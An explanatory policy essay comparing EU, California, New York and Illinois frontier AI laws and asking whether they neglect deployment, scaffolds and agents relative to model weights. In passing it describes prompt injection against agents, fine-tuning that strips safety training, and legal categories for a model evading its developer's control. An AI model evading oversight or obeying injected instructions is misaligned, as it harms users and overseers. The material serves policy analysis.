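# Whether AI laws focus too much on models and too little on deployment and systems

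## AI models, AI systems and the settings they are used in

The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The EU's rules are part of a wider law, the AI Act, while the three states have separate statutes for "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. Most of the duties in these rules concern trained models and fall on the companies that train them. Critics say this leaves out too much, because a model does nothing until someone builds it into a product for people to use, and much can go wrong at that stage that inspecting the model would not reveal. Defenders answer that the most dangerous abilities come from training, which only a few companies can afford.

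### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes how developers make one. They first gather and filter enormous amounts of text, images and other data. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

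Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models have tended to improve along fairly regular curves as compute and data grow, and lawmakers use training compute as a proxy, though only a rough one, for what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that developers now also get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to training compute.

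After training ends, the weights of today's language models mostly stay the same unless someone trains the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Often a different company does this. A firm might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images so that it does better on medical scans.

An AI system is a model together with the interface, instructions, tools, filters and other software that make it usable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. A filter that blocks requests for weapon designs is usually part of the system, so a person who downloads a model's weights does not get the filter.

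Some of the surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, lets a model plan, call tools, keep a memory or work with other models. Usage of the two terms varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and decides when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, treats the words as synonyms and adds that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together.

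An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal over several steps with limited human direction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and submits the claim. If the company's software flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. Without a connection to the expense software, the same model could read the receipts but not file them.

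A model may pass through several companies before it affects anyone. A developer trains the model, a downstream provider builds a system on its own or another company's model, and a deployer uses that system in its own activities. One firm can do all three, but a shop's customer-service chatbot may well involve three firms. The shop, as the deployer, probably knows more about the customers than the other two firms do, but less about the model's weights.

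### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer offers one general-purpose model, and three organisations build systems on it without fine-tuning. All three systems then use identical weights.

A school uses the model as a mathematics tutor. The users are teenagers, the system can only write text, and a teacher may or may not look at the conversations afterwards. An occasional wrong answer does limited damage, but a right answer given too early can do more, because the pupil copies it and learns nothing. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in which Bastani and colleagues tested this with 839 Turkish high-school students. One group practised with plain GPT-4, another with GPT-4 instructed to withhold direct answers, and a control group had no AI. The students with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group. On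 a later exam without AI, they scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group, while the group with the tutoring instructions scored only 0.01 below it.

Both groups used the same underlying model, so the gap between them came from the way the researchers had set it up. However, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes, the safeguards reduced a loss, and the trial did not show that people learned more with the guarded tutor than they would have with no tutor. A good first reply also doesn't show that a tutor will do well in a longer conversation. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark that tested eleven models in tutoring exchanges, found that the average rate of what it calls pedagogical harm rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in longer conversations. Using a larger model did not reliably help, since within one family of models a tenfold increase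 in size improved some scores and worsened others.

Schools can also have a person review a model's messages before pupils see them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised the model's drafts and approved the vast majority without edits. This is far closer oversight than having a teacher glance at a log once a week, and it costs far more.

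A hospital uses the same model for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The tool reads a nurse's notes and the patient's record and suggests a category, which the nurse can accept or change. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* explains that a rating that is too low endangers patients who cannot wait, and one that is too high takes scarce staff and beds from others. Most visits fall in the middle categories, where, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a small change in rating can greatly change how long a patient waits.

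The same study reports that language models' agreement with human raters on this job has ranged from 0.125 to 0.899 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models, patient data and evaluation methods differed across those results, so the range is little help in judging any one model. Trained nurses also misjudge a substantial minority of cases, so a fair test would compare nurses using the tool with nurses working without it. The nurse is the hospital's main safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can weaken that safeguard and is likely in a crowded emergency department.

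The third organisation is a software company, which puts the model in a scaffold and has it maintain a website. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a coding agent takes a description of a task, writes and tests code, saves the changes to the company's repository and installs them on a staging server, which is a test copy of the live service. If the company also lets the agent change the live servers, a mistaken command can take the site offline or delete customers' data before anyone has read it. In the school and the hospital, by contrast, the model's output goes to a person who can still ignore it.

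Much therefore depends on what the agent is permitted to do. Anthropic lets users of its products allow each kind of action, require approval for it or block it. It reports that people sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task produces dozens of them, and it responded by adding a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent starts. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process, such as an email or a web page. A successful attacker gains more when the agent has more tools, and would gain very little from a tutor that can only write text.

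Engineers knew long before language models that a system's risks depend on where it is used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) imagine the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it needs limits on the force it applies to frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

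### Five places where risk can arise

The first place is the model. Whatever training leaves in the weights, such as skill at finding security flaws or a habit of confidently stating falsehoods, is present wherever the model is used. The school, the hospital and the software company all inherit it, and none of them can easily inspect it.

The second is later modification. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, it runs weights the developer never tested. Goemans and colleagues expect this problem to grow if future models keep learning while in use, since a model that was safe at release could lose some of its safety training, either by accident or because a malicious user fed it bad data.

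The third layer is the surrounding software, which consists of the tutor's instructions, filters, tools and permissions. This software can restrict what a model does or let it do more. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, argues that this layer has become more important as AI has moved from single-turn text generation to long-running agents that act across many programs.

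The fourth place is interaction with other systems. Some agents already hand parts of a job to "subagents" that work in parallel, which Anthropic says makes the work harder for a user to follow and steer. Goemans and colleagues consider future markets in which many agents react to one another and one failure sets off the next. They also warn of monoculture, where so many organisations rely on one model that a subtle flaw in it turns up everywhere. That flaw is in the model's weights, but the scale of the harm depends on how widely the model is used.

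The fifth is the human setting, which covers who uses the system, under what pressure, who checks the output and who is harmed by a mistake. People can use the same product in very different ways. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54% of college students in science and technology used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

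A single accident can have causes in the model, the system and the setting. When a coding agent wipes a database, the model may have misread the request, the scaffold may have granted too much access, and the engineer may have stopped reading the approval requests. Better training and tighter permissions would each have helped. A legal duty on the developer can therefore lower risks that appear much later. For example, a model that reliably spots prompt injections makes careless configuration by any deployer less dangerous. A law's focus on models does not by itself show that it neglects systems and deployment.

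Goemans and colleagues use the term "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's capabilities. The main question is whether, in practice, laws built on this approach neglect later modification of the model, the software around it, interaction with it and the human setting. The origin of the approach is also disputed. Some critics say that lawmakers took it from AI developers, who had already written their own documents using it.

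### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The developer first chooses which threats to watch for, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each threat it sets a capability threshold, such as a model's being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Nine of the twelve frameworks have thresholds of this kind. The developer then tests the model, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. In seven frameworks, the developer commits to elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, because a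 weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. As a model nears or crosses a threshold, the developer strengthens its protection of the weights against theft and adds safeguards against misuse. Finally, it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026.

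OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra is an example of the procedure. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI strengthened the protection of the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring every agent application of it, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI took these steps because of a finding about the model, but most of them applied to the software and environment around it.

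Developers also acknowledge limits to their tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how the company meets the new laws, treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better scaffolds may later make the same model more capable. For influence operations, the framework prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

The frameworks cover a narrower range of harms. OpenAI's covers severe harm, and its examples are a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A few companies include other harms, such as unlawful discrimination at scale in NVIDIA's framework. But the common thresholds would not cover an AI tutor that leaves its pupils slightly worse at algebra or a triage tool that delays one patient at a time.

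## What the frontier AI laws regulate

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for trained models and finished systems. The California, New York and Illinois laws place duties only on the companies that train very large models. The scope of these laws depends heavily on a few definitions, and some of the defined words do not mean what an engineer would expect.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

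The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. This definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Act does not define "AI model" by itself.

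Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to defining where a model ends and a system begins. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. According to Recital 97, models are essential components of systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface", so a small addition is enough. The recital also lists an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software can call a model, as one way of putting a model on the market. So a developer that offers bare API access supplies a model, but the same weights become part of a system when the developer puts them behind a chat window. An API that comes with its own filters and web search is harder to classify.

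The distinction between models and systems has already mattered in legal disputes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which the developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault because the system components they had added to the underlying model had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to the product. This remedy changed the system, although at least part of the problem was in the model, whose weights may well have retained the data.

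Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties.

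These model duties partly cover deployment, because the provider must assess risks from the model's use as well as its development. However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The risk from a triage tool with a confusing screen would probably not qualify, even if many hospitals bought the tool, because a weaker model with the same screen would cause the same problems.

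The rules for systems depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients. A mathematics tutor is on the list if it evaluates pupils' learning, including to steer what they study next, but may not be if it only explains algebra. A coding agent that maintains an ordinary website is generally not high-risk, although the Commission holds that the definitions of model and system already cover agents.

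The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It must manage risks, check its data, keep records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. The oversight rules mention automation bias, which can lead a nurse to check a triage tool's output less carefully. The hospital, as the deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. A hospital also takes on the provider's duties if it turns a general chatbot not sold for medical use into a triage tool.

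The EU law has many rules about systems and the settings they are used in, but much of this does not apply yet. The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for most of the remaining provisions, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, 2 August 2028. The rules that bind companies at the end of 2026 will therefore focus more on models than the Act's full text does.

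### When selling a system counts as selling a model

The model duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system of its own and sells that system. A developer that sells only a finished product, such as a chatbot, and never offers its model separately therefore owes the duties for models in addition to any duties for systems.

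A company that trains a large model and uses it only in its own triage product must document the model and, above the compute threshold, test it for systemic risks. Once the high-risk rules apply, it must also show that the triage product is safe for its purpose. If a second company builds a rival product on the same model, the developer is responsible for the model and the second company for the rival product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

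An exception covers a developer's internal use of its own model, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is unclear whether the duties would apply if a developer used its most capable unreleased model for months to write code and run experiments. The sentence about systemic risk suggests that they would, but the exclusion in Article 3(63) for research and development before release suggests that they would not.

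### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the definitions that the other two states largely copied. It has applied since January 2026. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" closely resembles the EU's definition of an AI *system*:

| Element | EU AI Act: "AI system" | SB 53: "artificial intelligence model" |
|---|---|---|
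| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "an engineered or machine-based system" |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varies in its level of autonomy" |
| Goals | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | the same words |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same, without the commas |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | the same words |

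Both texts borrow their wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many lawmakers have used. The OECD uses this wording to define an AI system. Its explanatory memorandum describes a model as "a core component of an AI system", used to infer outputs from inputs. California therefore applied the OECD's definition of a system to models.

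The OECD's definition of a model has also changed over time. According to Sun and colleagues, its 2019 documents treated a model as a representation of the outside world, which a separate "operational logic" used to choose actions. In 2022 the OECD merged the two, and by 2024 its definition of a model covered almost anything that maps inputs to outputs. The OECD also stated that its definition of a system deliberately leaves liability aside, but legislators have since used its vocabulary to decide who owes a duty.

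Taken literally, California's definition of a "model" would include all of ChatGPT, with its filters, tools and web access. Developers must publish a new report when they release "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Under the literal reading, adding a powerful new scaffold might count as such a modification even if the weights were unchanged.

But a court would probably conclude from the rest of the statute that "model" means only the trained component. The statute defines a model weight as a number inside a frontier model that training adjusts, and it measures the model's size by training compute alone. It also refers to combining a model with "other software", which would make little sense if the model already included that software. The broad wording therefore gives a regulator only a fairly weak argument for looking at scaffolds. Even read literally, the law would not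 create duties for the school, the hospital or the software company, since it binds only the companies that train frontier models.

A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer, but not the computation the model performs while answering questions.

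A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. A hospital that fine-tunes a frontier model with a tiny fraction of the original compute would therefore almost certainly not count as a frontier developer.

SB 53 also uses "deploy" in an unusual way. Under the EU Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses a system. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. The term covers the developer's release of the model, not what a customer later does with it, so the law can regulate deployment in detail without placing any duty on a hospital that uses the model.

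### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the substantive duties in SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following things in that incident:

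- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Whether the second item applies depends on more than the model's weights. It may cover a destructive attack by an unsupervised agent but may not cover the same attack by the same model if an engineer meaningfully reviews each step. A developer cannot assess this risk properly without considering how people will use the model and what access they will give it.

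The definition excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", but only "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". This condition matters because nearly every useful model runs with other software. If a coding agent breaks into a power company's network using tools from its scaffold, the law still covers the risk, because the model contributed materially by choosing the targets and writing the attack. The exclusion applies if a conventional control program fails and causes an explosion, and a model only wrote the day's status report.

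Cases in between are harder, such as an accident in which the model's error and its excessive access both played a part. The developer and the company that set the permissions then each have an interest in blaming the other.

The thresholds exclude far more than the software clause does. Like the companies' own frameworks, they leave out small harms spread over many schools or hospitals. Even if a triage tool's delays killed more than 50 people in total, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and the tool would not have done any of the three things the law lists. SB 53 would leave such harms to other laws even if it regulated systems or deployments instead of models.

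### What developers must do in California

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes facts such as the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and the languages it supports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

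"Large" frontier developers, those with combined annual revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It must cover the main steps of the voluntary frameworks, such as capability thresholds and safeguards, as well as the company's use of outside evaluators and its internal governance. Their transparency reports must also summarise the risk assessments and their results.

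SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests, but the company must address a list of topics and keep to what it chooses. If OpenAI's framework commits it to monitoring every agent that runs on a dangerous model, as its measures for Astra did, OpenAI must carry out that monitoring, which is a safeguard on the system. Another company could rely mostly on training its model to refuse requests. So how much SB 53 regulates the software around a model depends a good deal on what developers write in their frameworks.

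### How New York and Illinois differ

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned the act with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text repeats California's definitions of a model, a frontier model, deployment and catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the system wording and the software exclusion (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

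New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while one in California must describe how the company "approaches" it. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the department has broad power to make rules. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners, and they share the cost of running the office.

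Another clause preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A developer could presumably blame a careless deployer or a badly built scaffold. The act itself places no duties on deployers or scaffold makers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. It doesn't define "artificial intelligence model", only "artificial intelligence", for which it borrows the system wording of the state's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act*. This avoids California's mismatch but leaves unclear where a model ends. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, had a neater solution. It used nearly the same words as California but called a model a "component of a system".

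The main novelty in the Illinois law is that, from 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this goes significantly further than the other two states. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

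This audit covers the company's conduct, and the auditor does not have to test the model or observe a hospital using it. A company with an unambitious framework could probably pass by following it. The audit would be more useful against a company that promised to monitor its agents carefully and then didn't.

### Duties that already go beyond the model

The term "model regulation" accurately describes what brings a company under these three statutes, but it is less accurate about what the company then has to do. Internal use is the clearest example. A model used only inside the company is never "deployed" in California's sense, yet large developers must still manage the catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, which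 the company can specify in California but the supervising office must agree to in New York. To assess internal use seriously, a developer has to examine which tools and networks its staff have connected to the model.

The rules on later modification are narrower. In all three states, a developer that substantially modifies its own model and releases it must publish a new transparency report, but large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. The original developer generally does not have to publish a new report when a customer fine-tunes the model. The EU's definition of a substantial modification applies to systems and covers changes that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. If a hospital supplier let its triage tool discharge patients without a nurse,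 the change could qualify even if the model's weights stayed the same.

The revenue test measures the company, not the model. Two companies could train equally capable models with equal compute, and only the one with more than $500 million in revenue would need a framework. The California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the test also exempts a well-funded start-up at the frontier that has little revenue yet.

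The state laws also leave existing legal duties in place, as New York's and Illinois's expressly provide. A hospital in Chicago, for example, is still liable for negligent care, whether or not it uses AI. The frontier laws do not address triage and so will not improve it, but their omission is weak evidence that triage is unregulated.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, examines how California is implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check the disclosures. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which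 receives reports under the law, and another works at Anthropic.

According to the study, California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models and a way to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Under "trust but verify", the state is therefore already trusting developers but has yet to build most of the means of checking them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a first step, and they want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

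By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to issue the first of its annual anonymised reports on the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The mandatory review does not cover "artificial intelligence model", "deploy" or "catastrophic risk", the three terms that most determine how far the law applies beyond model weights.

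The criteria for the review also favour the present approach. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets all three criteria reasonably well. A test based on what customers later build would do badly on the first, because the developer often cannot know that in advance.

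The table compares the four laws across the five places where risk can arise. The EU duties listed for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Where risk arises | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Documentation for general-purpose models; testing and risk reduction for those with systemic risk | Transparency reports above 10^26 operations; frameworks and risk assessments for large developers | As California, with more detailed frameworks | As California, with yearly audits of compliance from 2028 |
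| Later modification | New duties after substantial changes to high-risk systems; companies that modify a model become its provider only exceptionally | New report when the developer releases a substantially modified model; no duty on customers who fine-tune | As California | As California |
| Surrounding software | Direct requirements for high-risk systems | Indirect, through the developer's framework and only for catastrophic risk | As California | As California; the audit may check promised safeguards |
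| Interaction with other systems | Definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems | No separate duty; relevant if it could lead to a catastrophic incident | As California | As California |
| The human setting | Oversight, instructions and deployer duties for high-risk systems; bans on some uses | Developer publishes intended uses and restrictions; no duty on deployers | As California | As California |

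## The case for regulating the model

In 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies gave the first full statement of the argument for laws of this kind in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper covers highly capable foundation models that might threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It identifies three difficulties: a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or detected, safeguards on a released model may fail against determined users, and models spread quickly through open release, copying and theft.

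Many AI rules at the time focused on sensitive settings such as law enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were useful but incomplete, because a criminal can use a general-purpose model outside those settings. They wanted duties to begin during development and continue after release.

They described rules on frontier models as only one part of a broader set of policies. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops later in 2023, likewise wrote that frontier regulation would deal with only a small fraction of AI's policy problems. Discrimination and job losses, for example, mostly do not come from the most advanced systems. Critics who show only that model rules are insufficient therefore leave much of the defenders' case unanswered. They would also have to show that the model is a bad place to intervene, or that rules on models crowd out better ones.

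### One model behind many products

A single model can support thousands of products. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites Microsoft's figures for its service that lets customers build on OpenAI's models. More than 1,000 organisations used it in early 2023, and more than 18,000 by the end of that year. One improvement to the model can reach most of those customers at once. To get the same result by regulating the customers, a regulator would have to supervise all of them, including many small firms with no safety staff. The paper calls rules on the original developers a "sensible starting point", because these companies generally have the resources to reduce risks.

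Leaving safety to the companies that build applications can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts its technology. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

A simple case of their equations shows the problem. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, the companies split revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and the developer earns 3. Now suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 1.6. The developer can stop paying for safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer then earns 3.2, and the product's safety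 falls from 2 to 1.6. (The split is fixed here, whereas in the full model the companies bargain over it.)

In the paper's example with three specialists, regulating the developer alone raised safety slightly in all three applications, but regulating both sides worked best. The result is theoretical and treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In practice, one company often can't make up for the other's failures. A better model does not fix a confusing screen in a triage tool, for example. Laufer and colleagues also warn that rules on the developer alone could give a "free pass" to specialists who profit from risky uses. Their analysis therefore supports regulating the developer, but not only the developer.

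### How far the model limits the system

What an AI system does depends partly on what its model learned in training. If a model learned almost nothing useful about virology, it is unlikely to give expert answers about pathogens just because a developer changes the instructions in a tutoring product. A convincing test of the model could therefore rule out some dangers for every product built on it.

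However, other people can raise the limit on what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available, and note that a model performs much better with a calculator and a search engine. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques applied after training improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A developer who tests only the bare model may therefore certify a limit that a customer soon exceeds. One remedy Williams and colleagues discuss is a "buffer", where the developer allows for likely modifications by taking stricter precautions than the original model needs.

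Fine-tuning causes a more serious problem for upstream rules, which bind the original developer. It can cheaply remove safety training while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. This can also happen by accident. Williams and colleagues describe one study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safeguards. A hospital supplier could weaken them this way without noticing. The efficiency argument partly fails, because a safeguard in the weights reaches customers only if they leave it in place.

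Williams and colleagues reply that the law could make developers responsible for some of this risk. It could require them to vet customers who want to fine-tune a model, check whether the fine-tuned model has lost its safeguards, and withdraw access if it has. These requirements are practical only while the developer controls access to the weights.

### Weights that nobody can recall

No one can reliably recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They later took their model offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed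 public.

Far more people could afford to misuse one of the most advanced models than to make one, because training one cost tens of millions of dollars at the time. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, later rules on its users will not restrain the people most likely to abuse it. A check before release may be the last effective one, and developers have to start protecting the model from theft even earlier.

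This argument is weaker for models that stay on a company's own servers, where the developer can correct mistakes more easily by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. Controlling the weights may also only delay others from getting the same capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years, and a law that binds the first developer may not apply to them. A delay is still useful if, for example, software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find. However, open release lets outside researchers study models and lowers costs for everyone else, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to restrict it only for the most dangerous models.

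Controls on models already in use do not fully replace early action. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty such controls and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own copy of the model, and fine-tuning can remove the controls that sit inside the model. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgments, though a second person independently rated seven of the controls and gave five of them the same rating.

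### Who knows enough to make a model safe

The company that trains a model knows what data it used, can examine the weights and can retrain the model. A business that uses the model through an API can usually do none of this. Williams and colleagues point out that such a business may be unable to find a risk in the model, or to fix one it finds. If the law made a school responsible for a dangerous ability hidden in its mathematics tutor, the school could do little except stop using the tutor.

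The argument for placing a legal duty on developers depends on their incentives as well as their knowledge. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public interest, while regulators lack expertise and information. They therefore recommend that the law begin with broad principles, that regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers apply them, and that governments build up their own expertise.

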